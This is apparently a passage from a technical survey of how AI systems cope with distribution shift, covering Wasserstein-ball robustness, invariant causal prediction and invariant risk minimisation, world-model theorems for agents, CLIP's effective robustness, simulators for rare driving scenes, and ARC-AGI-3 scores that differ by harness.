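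Everything so far takes the family as given. For Wasserstein balls, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to set the radius. Engineers can derive it from statistical theory, tune it on validation data, or choose it to balance robustness against caution.

The statistical derivation sets the radius by how far a sample of N examples is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. This accounts for sampling error but not for a change of city. As N grows, the radius shrinks to zero, so a company with unlimited recordings would end up with a family containing only its own mixture of Phoenix and Los Angeles. Shrinking the radius also takes a lot of data. If each example has m measurements, where m is at least 3, the radius eventually shrinks in proportion to N to the power −1/m, so halving it takes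 2ᵐ times as much data. With ten measurements that is 1,024 times as much, and an image has many thousands of measurements.

The distance matters as much as the radius, as a small investment problem shows. Suppose asset A has an expected return of 8% and asset B has one of 2%, and the size of a shift is the sum of the changes in the two returns. The worst shift of size ε (in percentage points) falls entirely on the larger holding. It leaves an investor with everything in A a return of 8 − ε percent, and one who splits the money equally a return of 5 − ε/2 percent. When ε is below 6, the robust choice is to put everything in A. When ε is above 6, the robust choice is to split the money equally, and the record of which asset did better no longer affects the decision. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar general theorem that dividing the money equally among all available assets becomes optimal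 as the radius of a Wasserstein ball grows.

If we instead measure a shift by the largest change in any one return, a shift of size ε can lower both returns by ε at once, and every way of dividing the money then loses exactly ε. The robust investor therefore makes the same choice as one who took no precautions. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) identifies this problem in a more general setting, where the robust adjustment does not distinguish among feasible allocations. So a company may report that it optimised against the worst case over a wide family even though the family did not affect its decision.

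### Learning the family from data

Choosing a family by hand can also be circular. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) discusses this for spurious correlations, which are associations that help prediction in training but weaken or reverse elsewhere. For example, most pictures of waterbirds in one standard dataset have water in the background. To find out which associations are spurious, engineers need environments where those associations fail, but they can't construct such environments without already knowing which associations are spurious.

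Their answer is to learn a distribution over transformations of the data, such as rotations or changes of colour, while training the predictor. They also prove a bound for other distributions over these transformations. If a new distribution is within KL divergence ρ of the learned one, the predictor's average error under it is at most the training error, plus a PAC-Bayes term, plus √(ρ/2). For ρ = 0.02, the last term is 10 percentage points. The PAC-Bayes term depends on the number of data points and not on the number of environments, because a computer can apply every transformation to every example. Engineers can therefore generate many environments, but only those that their list of transformations can produce. A transformation with zero probability in the learned distribution also has zero probability in every distribution the bound covers, because the bound applies only within a KL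 ball around the learned one.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses one model to predict the centre of the ball and another to predict its radius. A calibration step then corrects the radius using T earlier tasks for which the right answer is known. For each task, Guo calculates how far the needed radius exceeded the predicted one, sorts these excesses from smallest to largest, and adds the one at position 0.95(T + 1), rounded up, to the next predicted radius. The new ball contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability if the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the tasks is equally likely.

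The number of environments limits this method as well. A finite 95% radius needs at least 19 earlier tasks. Guo's main test on real market returns had 12, so the required position was the 13th, which doesn't exist, and the only valid radius was infinite.

Guo also tested what happens when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks, simulating 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the ball contained the true distribution, with the distance approximated numerically. The target was 95%.

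| Condition | Ball around a learned prediction | Ball around the plain data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs within the familiar range | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| Inputs below the familiar range | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Inputs above the familiar range | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction model deliberately wrong | 19.4 | 68.9 |

An extra safety margin raised the 19.4% only to 33.2%. The more elaborate family did about as well as the simple one in familiar conditions and worse everywhere else. Better calibration did not improve decisions either. In a newsvendor problem, balls with average radii of about 10 and 27 led to the same orders, because the radius added the same penalty to every possible order.

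### When the family is wrong

If the true distribution lies outside the family, the bound gives no information about the error, though it may still happen to hold. In another of Guo's experiments, with simulated portfolios, one method's balls contained the true distribution in none of 4,000 tasks by the approximate measure, yet its upper limit on expected cost held every time. The proof gives no reason to expect this, and someone who relies on the limit can't tell whether it will hold when the true distribution is outside the ball.

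Widening the family reduces this danger, but the added caution sacrifices more performance. A driving policy that must be safe in every city allowed by a large Wasserstein ball may wait at every junction. Critics also argue that no formal family can include possibilities nobody has thought of, an objection that is part of the fourth view.

A defender can reply that the other approaches also stop working somewhere, and that people know where to look for the failure only if the family is stated. In the earlier example, a ball with ε = 0.1 allows at most 1% of images at distance 10 or more. If 3% of the images from the cars in Boston are that far away, the company knows without any labels that its guarantee no longer applies. But this check examines only the images, so it can miss a change in the right answers. For example, a red light in New York may look familiar even though the rule on turning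 right is different there.

The defender can also revise the family as evidence comes in. Guo simulated a sequence of 1,500 observations in which conditions changed. A radius that adapted to recent errors kept the true distribution inside the ball 94.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a fixed rule. The adaptive radius took 123 observations to recover after the abrupt change. This is a good result for a portfolio that can survive 123 bad days, but it is much less useful when false lane markings cause the first car that encounters them to hit a barrier.

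## Second view: rely on causes that stay the same

The first view limits how far the deployment data may differ from the training data, whatever caused the difference. A second group of researchers focuses instead on which processes in the world have changed. They expect most changes of environment to alter only a few processes, so a predictor built on the stable ones can keep working even when the others change greatly.

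### Causal graphs and interventions

Suppose the company's cars also have a rear camera. At a junction, the traffic light influences whether a competent driver waits, and if the driver waits, the car behind has to stop. A causal graph shows each direct influence as an arrow:

$$\text{light}\;\to\;\text{decision}\;\to\;\text{car behind}$$

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the causal mechanism of a variable as

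$$X_i\leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i),N_i)$$

where Pa stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and N for random noise. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the influence runs one way. Changing the light changes the decision, but moving the car behind does not change the light.

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. Forcing the light to stay red is an intervention, and so is parking a car behind ours. In the recordings, a stopped car behind ours is strong evidence that our driver is waiting. If somebody parks a car there while the light is green, the right decision is still to go, but a policy that has learned to copy the car behind will wait.

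The expectation that most mechanisms survive a change is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As stated in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023), the principle is that a change in one mechanism neither influences the others nor gives information about them. This is an assumption about the world, plausible for cameras and ice but less so for people, who may start to jump red lights if the city makes them longer.

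### Three grades of shift

We can grade a shift by how much of the causal model still holds afterwards.

1. The mechanism that the prediction relies on is intact, though other things may have changed. Boston may have longer red lights and fewer cars behind, but drivers there still wait at red.
2. That mechanism has changed, but the variables are the same. The rule on turning right at a red light changes in this way between Los Angeles and New York.
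3. New variables, actors or selection effects appear, which the original graph cannot express. The hostile group that paints false lane markings is a new actor. A selection effect arises if, say, the company deletes every recording that ends in a collision.

Only shifts of the first grade are mechanism-preserving. A shift's grade also depends on the predictor, because two predictors for the same problem can rely on different mechanisms.

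### A cause, an effect and five situations

Take three numerical variables with this causal model:

$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,1),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,\,0.1)$$

N(0, v) is bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and variance v. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y that tracks it closely, as a symptom tracks a disease. The task is to predict Y.

The best prediction from the cause alone is X₁, which has a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both variables is (X₁ + 10X₂)/11, which gives most of the weight to the effect, X₂, and has an error of 0.09. Ordinary training would pick the second rule. The table shows the errors of both rules after various changes, without retraining.

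| What changes | Error using X₁ only | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.09 |
| The variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 100 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The noise in X₂ rises from variance 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Y's own mechanism becomes Y ← −X₁ + noise | 5 | 0.12 |
| A new, unlisted cause adds variance 4 to Y | 5 | 0.12 |

If e is the noise in Y and u is the noise in X₂, the rule that uses both X₁ and X₂ has error (e − 10u)/11. Its mean square is (1 + 100 × 10)/121, which gives the 8.3. When Y's mechanism flips, the error becomes (−2X₁ + e − 10u)/11, with a mean square of (4 + 1 + 10)/121, or about 0.12. The causal rule's error becomes −2X₁ + e, with a mean square of 5.

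The causal predictor is therefore safe against only some shifts. Its error is unaffected by any change in how X₂ arises, even one that makes the other rule's error arbitrarily large. But when the mechanism that produces Y changes, the effect, X₂, is the better predictor, because it still depends on Y in the same way.

Selection can make the causal rule inaccurate even if no equation changes. Suppose the archive keeps only cases in which Y is positive. Among cases where X₁ is 0, the average of Y is 0 before selection and about 0.8 in the archive.

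In familiar conditions, the causal rule's error is eleven times the other rule's. If the only possible change is that X₂ becomes noisier, the causal rule has the lower expected error only when the probability of that change is above one in nine. Advocates of causal prediction would reply that nobody knows this probability, and that they aim to limit the worst case.

The strongest claims for this view exclude the cases in the last two rows of the table. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* presents a theorem that a predictor built on causal features attains the best possible error however the environments vary, but the proof assumes that changes of environment never alter the equation for Y.

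### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. Many American hospitals use a program from Epic Systems that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. The records include vital signs, several of which are effects of sepsis. In early 2020 a new virus began to produce similar signs, and no causal graph drawn in 2019 would have included the virus.

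*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The total number of sepsis alerts rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the University of Michigan Hospital switched the program off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

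A new cause of fever can make fever a weaker predictor of sepsis. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis, and 80% of them have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. A patient with a fever then has about a 30% chance of having sepsis. If a virus raises the share of other patients with a fever to 30%, that chance falls to about 12%, even though sepsis causes fever as often as before.

The 43% figure refers to alerts, not mistakes. Some COVID-19 patients developed sepsis, and the remaining patients were probably sicker on average because planned operations had been cancelled. So the figure reflects both a new cause and a change in who was in hospital. Still, it shows how quickly a program's output can change when both happen at once.

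### Testing which predictors are invariant

If engineers aren't given the causal graph, they have to find the causes of Y in data. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; published 2016) proposed a method that does this by comparing environments, usually called invariant causal prediction. It relies on the fact that, in a causal model, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, as long as no intervention acts on Y itself.

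The procedure tests every subset of the candidate variables to see whether one regression rule, with the same distribution of leftover errors, fits all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose we have data from the model above and from a second environment, where X₁ has variance 4 and the noise in X₂ has variance 10. The table gives the best linear rule in each environment and the variance of its errors.

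| Variables used | First environment | Second environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | predict 0; variance 2 | predict 0; variance 5 | no |
| X₁ | X₁; variance 1 | X₁; variance 1 | yes |
| X₂ | 0.95X₂; variance 0.10 | 0.33X₂; variance 3.33 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂; variance 0.09 | 0.91X₁ + 0.09X₂; variance 0.91 | no |

Only X₁ passes, so the method reports X₁ as a cause. This works even if we don't know which variables the second environment altered, which is useful because people can rarely say exactly what differs between two hospitals or two cities.

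Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists knocked out yeast genes. One gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary observations, so a model that predicts it without using any other gene fails the test. When the model used the activity of a particular second gene, the difference between the two settings was no longer significant.

The method is cautious by design. If the environments are identical, every subset passes, and the method selects no causes because the subsets have no variable in common. The engineer can set the confidence level, say 95%, for the claim that every selected variable is a direct cause of Y. This guarantee requires that no environment changes Y's mechanism. The main version also requires that no hidden variable influences both Y and its predictors, though the paper extends the method to some cases with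 hidden variables.

If Y's mechanism changes to −X₁ + noise in the second environment and nothing else changes, X₁ alone fails the test, while X₂ alone and the empty set of variables both pass. The method again identifies no causes. This failure is sensible, but it leaves the engineer without a causal predictor.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Trying every subset of variables is impractical for images. Thirty candidate variables have more than a billion subsets, and a photograph has far more than 30 pixels, none of which is a cause in any useful sense. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would find the stable features itself. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand, so it misclassifies cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the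 background is unreliable. Ordinary training loses this information because it shuffles the pictures together.

They also explain why minimising the largest error over the training environments doesn't solve the problem. Under mild conditions, this gives the same result as minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and every such average in their example rewards reliance on X₂. If the noise in Y has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, this training protects against variances in between. A predictor that uses only X₁ has the same relation to Y at any noise level.

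Invariant risk minimisation splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R_e(w\circ\Phi)\le R_e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e$$

The sum is the usual training error over the training environments. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible for these features in each environment separately. In the worked example, a representation that keeps X₂ violates the constraint because the best weights on X₁ and X₂ change between environments.

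The constraint is too hard to impose directly, so the practical version adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here Φ gives the whole prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if no small change in w would reduce the error in any training environment. Engineers choose λ, the weight given to the penalty.

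Arjovsky and colleagues specify which environments their method covers. An intervention may change any mechanism except Y's, and may change the noise in Y within limits, but the average of Y given its causes has to stay the same. This rules out replacing X₁ by −X₁. When all relations are linear, they prove that a representation that is invariant across enough varied training environments is invariant across all the environments the method covers. For d observed variables and a representation of rank r (the number of independent features it keeps), "enough" is about d − r + d/r, which is 910 environments for 1,000 variables and rank 100. They call this pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. They could not prove a comparable result for non-linear relations.

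### How the method can fail

The practical penalty checks much less than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves that training with this penalty can miss the right invariance even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training.

In a small problem of this kind, the answer Y is +1 or −1, and there are two clues. Clue X₁ agrees with Y 90% of the time in every city, while clue X₂ agrees 80% of the time in one training city and 75% in the other. The clues' errors are independent given Y. The best rule that uses only X₁ is 0.8X₁, which has a squared error of 0.36 in every city. This rule and 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ both have zero penalty in the two training cities, but the second has lower squared errors, 0.30 and 0.33. The method therefore ranks the second rule above 0.8X₁, however large λ is.

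If X₂ agrees with Y only 10% of the time in a third city, the chosen rule has an error of 0.76 there. Ordinary training would have given roughly 0.69X₁ + 0.25X₂, with an error of 0.61. The penalty for the chosen rule is zero in the third city too, because the penalty measures only whether rescaling the whole prediction would reduce the error, and rescaling can't correct for X₂ now usually disagreeing with Y.

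Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a different problem that also affects the original constraint. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and d_e other features relate to it differently in each one. They assume unlimited data from each training environment. When relations are linear and there are more than d_e environments, the method recovers the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With d_e environments or fewer, it relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best stable predictor.

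Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable when their changes between cities cancel out. Suppose two features have averages (2, 1) times Y in Phoenix and (1, 2) times Y in Los Angeles, each with noise of variance 1. Their sum averages 3Y in both cities, so it looks invariant in data from these cities alone, and its sign gives the right answer about 98% of the time. In a city where the averages are (−2, −1) times Y, the same rule is right about 2% of the time. A third training city with averages (1, 1) times Y would have exposed the problem, since the sum would average 2Y there. Each additional unstable feature requires another training city, and street images may have thousands of such features.

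For non-linear relations, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and almost always agree with the best stable predictor on training data. But in any environment far enough from those in training, this predictor gives nearly the same answers as an ordinarily trained one. If the unstable features have reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The results also extend to several later methods that use a similar penalty.

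A defender can fairly answer that the non-linear result proves only that a bad solution exists, and that training might not find it. But any protection then comes from the choice of network and training procedure, not from the objective. Field tests have addressed the separate question of whether causal predictors do better on real data.

### What a robust agent must have learned

The methods so far use causal assumptions to try to achieve robustness. Conversely, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever the training method.

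The interventions are local, meaning that each changes a variable without reference to the others. Examples are setting a variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, and swapping yes for no. The set also includes mixtures, in which one intervention occurs with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must then choose a policy without further training. Telling the agent makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope with unannounced shifts can also cope with announced ones.

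The proof recovers the causal model by watching when the agent changes its mind. Suppose a car can cross a bridge or wait. Crossing a clear bridge is worth 1, crossing an icy one is worth −9, and waiting is worth 0. We want to find p, the probability of ice after a freezing night. We tell the agent that the night was made to freeze with probability q, and that otherwise somebody cleared the bridge. The chance of ice is qp, so crossing is worth on average

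$$(1-qp)-9qp=1-10qp$$

An optimal agent crosses when q is small and waits once q passes 1/(10p). If it switches at q = 0.25, then p is 0.4. We can repeat this for warm nights by mixing them with nights on which somebody has iced the bridge. If the probability of ice differs between warm and freezing nights, freezing nights cause ice. We can therefore infer both the causal arrows and the probabilities from the agent's choices.

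If an agent has zero regret, the method recovers the exact causal model of every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the method may miss some weak arrows. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to calculate a policy with proportionally small regret.

This converse covers interventions on any mechanism, including Y's. If an agent with the causal model from the worked example learns that Y is now −X₁ + noise, it can predict −X₁ instead, and its error returns to 1. A causal model can therefore do more than a fixed causal predictor, but only if the agent is told what has changed or can work it out, and a car arriving in New York often lacks that information.

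The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects the utility only directly, not by changing other variables that influence it. Labelling an image fits this, but driving through a city does not, since each turn changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like driving. The theorem also assumes that whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function, and that the best decision depends on the environment. It holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes finely tuned exceptions. The largest assumption is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, and no real system has shown that. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.

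Even a large amount of data on two variables may show how often each combination of values occurs without showing which variable causes the other. The result implies that an agent must know this direction to handle shifts in both variables, so it has to get it from interventions, data on shifted environments or some further assumption.

### Changes that are not interventions

Richens and Everitt list shifts that interventions cannot produce, such as changes to the set of variables, including the decision or utility variables, and the introduction of selection bias. These are shifts of the third grade, so even a perfect causal model of the old variables provides no guarantee under them.

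The problem can be partly solved if somebody has measured the new variable. Guo and colleagues imagine a hospital laboratory that records lifestyle, blood tests and disease, and a research laboratory that records blood tests and genomes but not disease. The research laboratory wants to predict disease from its own measurements. Requiring the two laboratories' predictors to agree, on average, about the shared blood tests isn't enough to settle the answer, because predictors arbitrarily far apart can all meet that requirement.

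The hospital's prediction errors contain more information, however. If a gene affects the disease more in patients with a high value on some blood test, the hospital's predictions will be less accurate for those patients because it has no genome data. Under assumptions that include independent causes and additive noise, researchers can use the pattern of errors to work out how strongly the unmeasured cause affects the disease at each blood value. But they must already know that this cause exists and have measured it somewhere, which was not true of the new coronavirus in 2019.

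### Models of the world in agents with many goals

A later theorem from the same group covers agents whose actions do change what happens next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of each transition (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with an error of at most

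$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability one half is at most 0.105, and it shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. An agent that plans only for the immediate next step need not have learned such a model.

They tested the idea on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

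The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the transition probabilities never change, so it does not show that the agent could cope with a new environment. Richens and colleagues point out that this requires strictly more knowledge. An agent can plan perfectly in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know this if somebody intervenes on one of them.

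The bound is also weak for rare events. With the same n and δ, a transition with probability 0.001 has an error limit of 0.0067, more than six times its probability, so a model that assigns it zero probability is well within the limit. An agent can therefore be good at pursuing many goals without having learned about the rare transitions that may do the most damage.

Neither theorem specifies how an agent should acquire its model. An engineer might draw a causal graph by hand, search for invariances across cities, or train a large network on so many environments that it learns the causal structure implicitly.

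## Third view: train on so much that little is left outside

A third group of researchers trains models on datasets so large and varied that few situations fall outside them, without specifying a family of environments or a causal graph. The developers of the leading AI models mostly work this way.

Varied data reduce several of the difficulties above. In the two-worlds argument, the unavoidable error depends on how much of deployment lies outside the training support, so adding recordings from snowy cities lowers it. Invariant risk minimisation needs more training environments than there are unstable features, and a collection from thousands of towns might have enough. Varied data also weaken spurious correlations without anyone having to identify them. If the pictures show cows on beaches, in barns and in car parks, grass is a poor predictor of cows, and a model trained in the ordinary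 way is less likely to rely on it.

Large models have also solved problems that earlier systems could not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, recounts the history of ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private test puzzles. Making language models larger helped little, but training them to reason at length before answering helped a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

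The strongest form of this view is that a model may cope with situations missing from its training data if broad training has taught it how to work out unfamiliar rules.

### How quickly the gaps close

Suppose the driving company sorts its recordings into kinds of scene, such as "mattress on the motorway". The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, gives the chance that the next scene is of a kind not yet recorded:

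$$\Pr(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

If n scenes have been recorded and n₁ kinds of scene appear exactly once, the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is roughly n₁/n. This is because exactly n₁ of the n recorded scenes have no other scene of their kind in the record, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. With 10 million scenes and 50,000 kinds that appear once, the chance is about 0.5%.

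More data lowers the unseen share at a rate that depends on how many rare kinds there are. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a above 1, the unseen share shrinks roughly in proportion to n to the power −(1 − 1/a), where n is the amount of data. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the unseen share tenfold when a = 2, but only 2.5-fold when a = 1.25.

The estimate depends on the next scene coming from the same source as the recorded ones. It therefore does not apply after a move to London, or against an opponent who looks for kinds of scene missing from the recordings.

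### Effective robustness and the CLIP experiments

If broad training works, broadly trained models should lose less accuracy on shifted data. Simply comparing accuracy on shifted data is misleading, because models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too (the pattern known as accuracy on the line). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts:

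$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

The function β predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. To estimate β, researchers convert each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which makes the trend nearly straight, then plot many ordinary models and fit a line.

The familiar data are usually ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One shifted test set, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the procedure that produced the original test photographs. People do about equally well on both, but most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost only about 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, they would score about 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, so the CLIP model has an effective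 robustness of about 6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be bad. Suppose a training method lowers a model's accuracy from 75% to 50% on ImageNet and from 63% to 45% on ImageNetV2, and ordinary models with 50% on ImageNet get 36% on ImageNetV2. The resulting model has an effective robustness of 9 points, although the method made it worse on both datasets. The 2020 paper therefore also measures relative robustness, the change a method causes in accuracy on the shifted dataset, which is −18 points here.

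CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. It learned to match 400 million web images with their accompanying texts, and it classifies a picture by finding the phrase that fits it best. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested which difference mattered. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with these texts and another on the same images with class labels. Both models showed roughly the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets, so the use of language did not explain CLIP's gain in robustness. When they took a more varied set of Flickr photographs and reduced the captions to class labels, they matched the performance of CLIP training on those photographs.

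Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the images caused almost all of the gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the models above the line as those trained on substantially more data, but a larger dataset isn't necessarily more diverse. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Ten times as many recordings from Phoenix would presumably make the driving policy more accurate there without increasing its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also cite a finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily as engineers fine-tune a broad model on a narrower dataset, so a company that adapts such a model to Phoenix may lose some of that robustness.

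It is hard to decide which data counts as familiar when models have different training sets. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on ImageNet and also against accuracy on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The choice of comparison dataset matters because ImageNet is familiar to a model trained on it but is just another test set for a model trained on the web. The web-trained model might look robust on an ImageNet plot simply because the shifted photographs resemble its own training data.

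The CLIP results are now dated, and the measure is hard to apply to the leading models of 2026. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't choose a familiar test set, and the old shifted test sets have been on the web for years. Evaluators have therefore started building tasks that they hope no model has seen.

### Producing rare scenes on purpose

Engineers can also widen the data deliberately. In domain randomisation, a simulator changes the lighting, textures, friction and camera position at random in every training run. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should fall within them, even though no single simulated world is accurate.

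The more settings a simulator has, the harder it is to cover the real value of every one. Suppose it has 20 settings, and each range has an independent 95% chance of including the real value. The chance that all 20 do is 36%. A policy may still work if a real value falls slightly outside its range, but a simulator that doesn't model wind can't vary it. Wide ranges also make a policy cautious. A driving policy that can't tell how much grip the tyres have, even from the car's recent movements, has to brake early on dry roads in case they are icy.

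A generative world model reduces the need to program each setting. It is a network that learns from video to produce what a camera would see next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars in American cities, built one from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and diverse set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce readings from lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Engineers can control the car's movements, arrange roads and other road users, or describe a scene in words. The simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and snow on a street lined with palm trees.

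The simulator can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because no camera recorded what was there. Waymo's model fills in the missing parts.

Such a simulator can combine things that its videos show separately. If some of the videos show cars sliding on ice, it may generate thousands of driving examples with icy roads, which is an improvement over a company's own recordings. But the two-worlds argument applies to the simulator too, because its output would be the same in any two worlds that gave it the same training data and instructions. For example, ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so the simulator has to extrapolate an elephant's reflections from those of other objects.

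Someone also has to request unusual scenes, such as the one with the elephant. A search program could request scenes automatically and keep those that the driving policy handles badly, but it would still depend on the simulator to predict the consequences correctly. Waymo presents the system as a way to prepare for rare events and as a more rigorous safety test. Its announcement shows many generated scenes but reports no measurements of how closely they match reality or how much they improve the driving.

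### ARC-AGI-3: tasks built to be new

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games in the set, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

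There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the designers deliberately made unlike the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete it on first contact. A player's score on a level depends on how many moves a (the player's) and h (a typical successful human's) took:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets 1% for the level, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

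Scores also depend on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model only recent history and the notes that the model saves. The provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. The table gives the best scores on private games, with GPT-5.6 Sol included for comparison.

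| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Progress was uneven. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses.

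Memory limits explain part of the low early scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 96.7% in its provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are general-purpose and available to all users.

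Harnesses built for particular games are less informative. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, but it used the public games, which ARC Prize excludes from its official scores. In ARC Prize's tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

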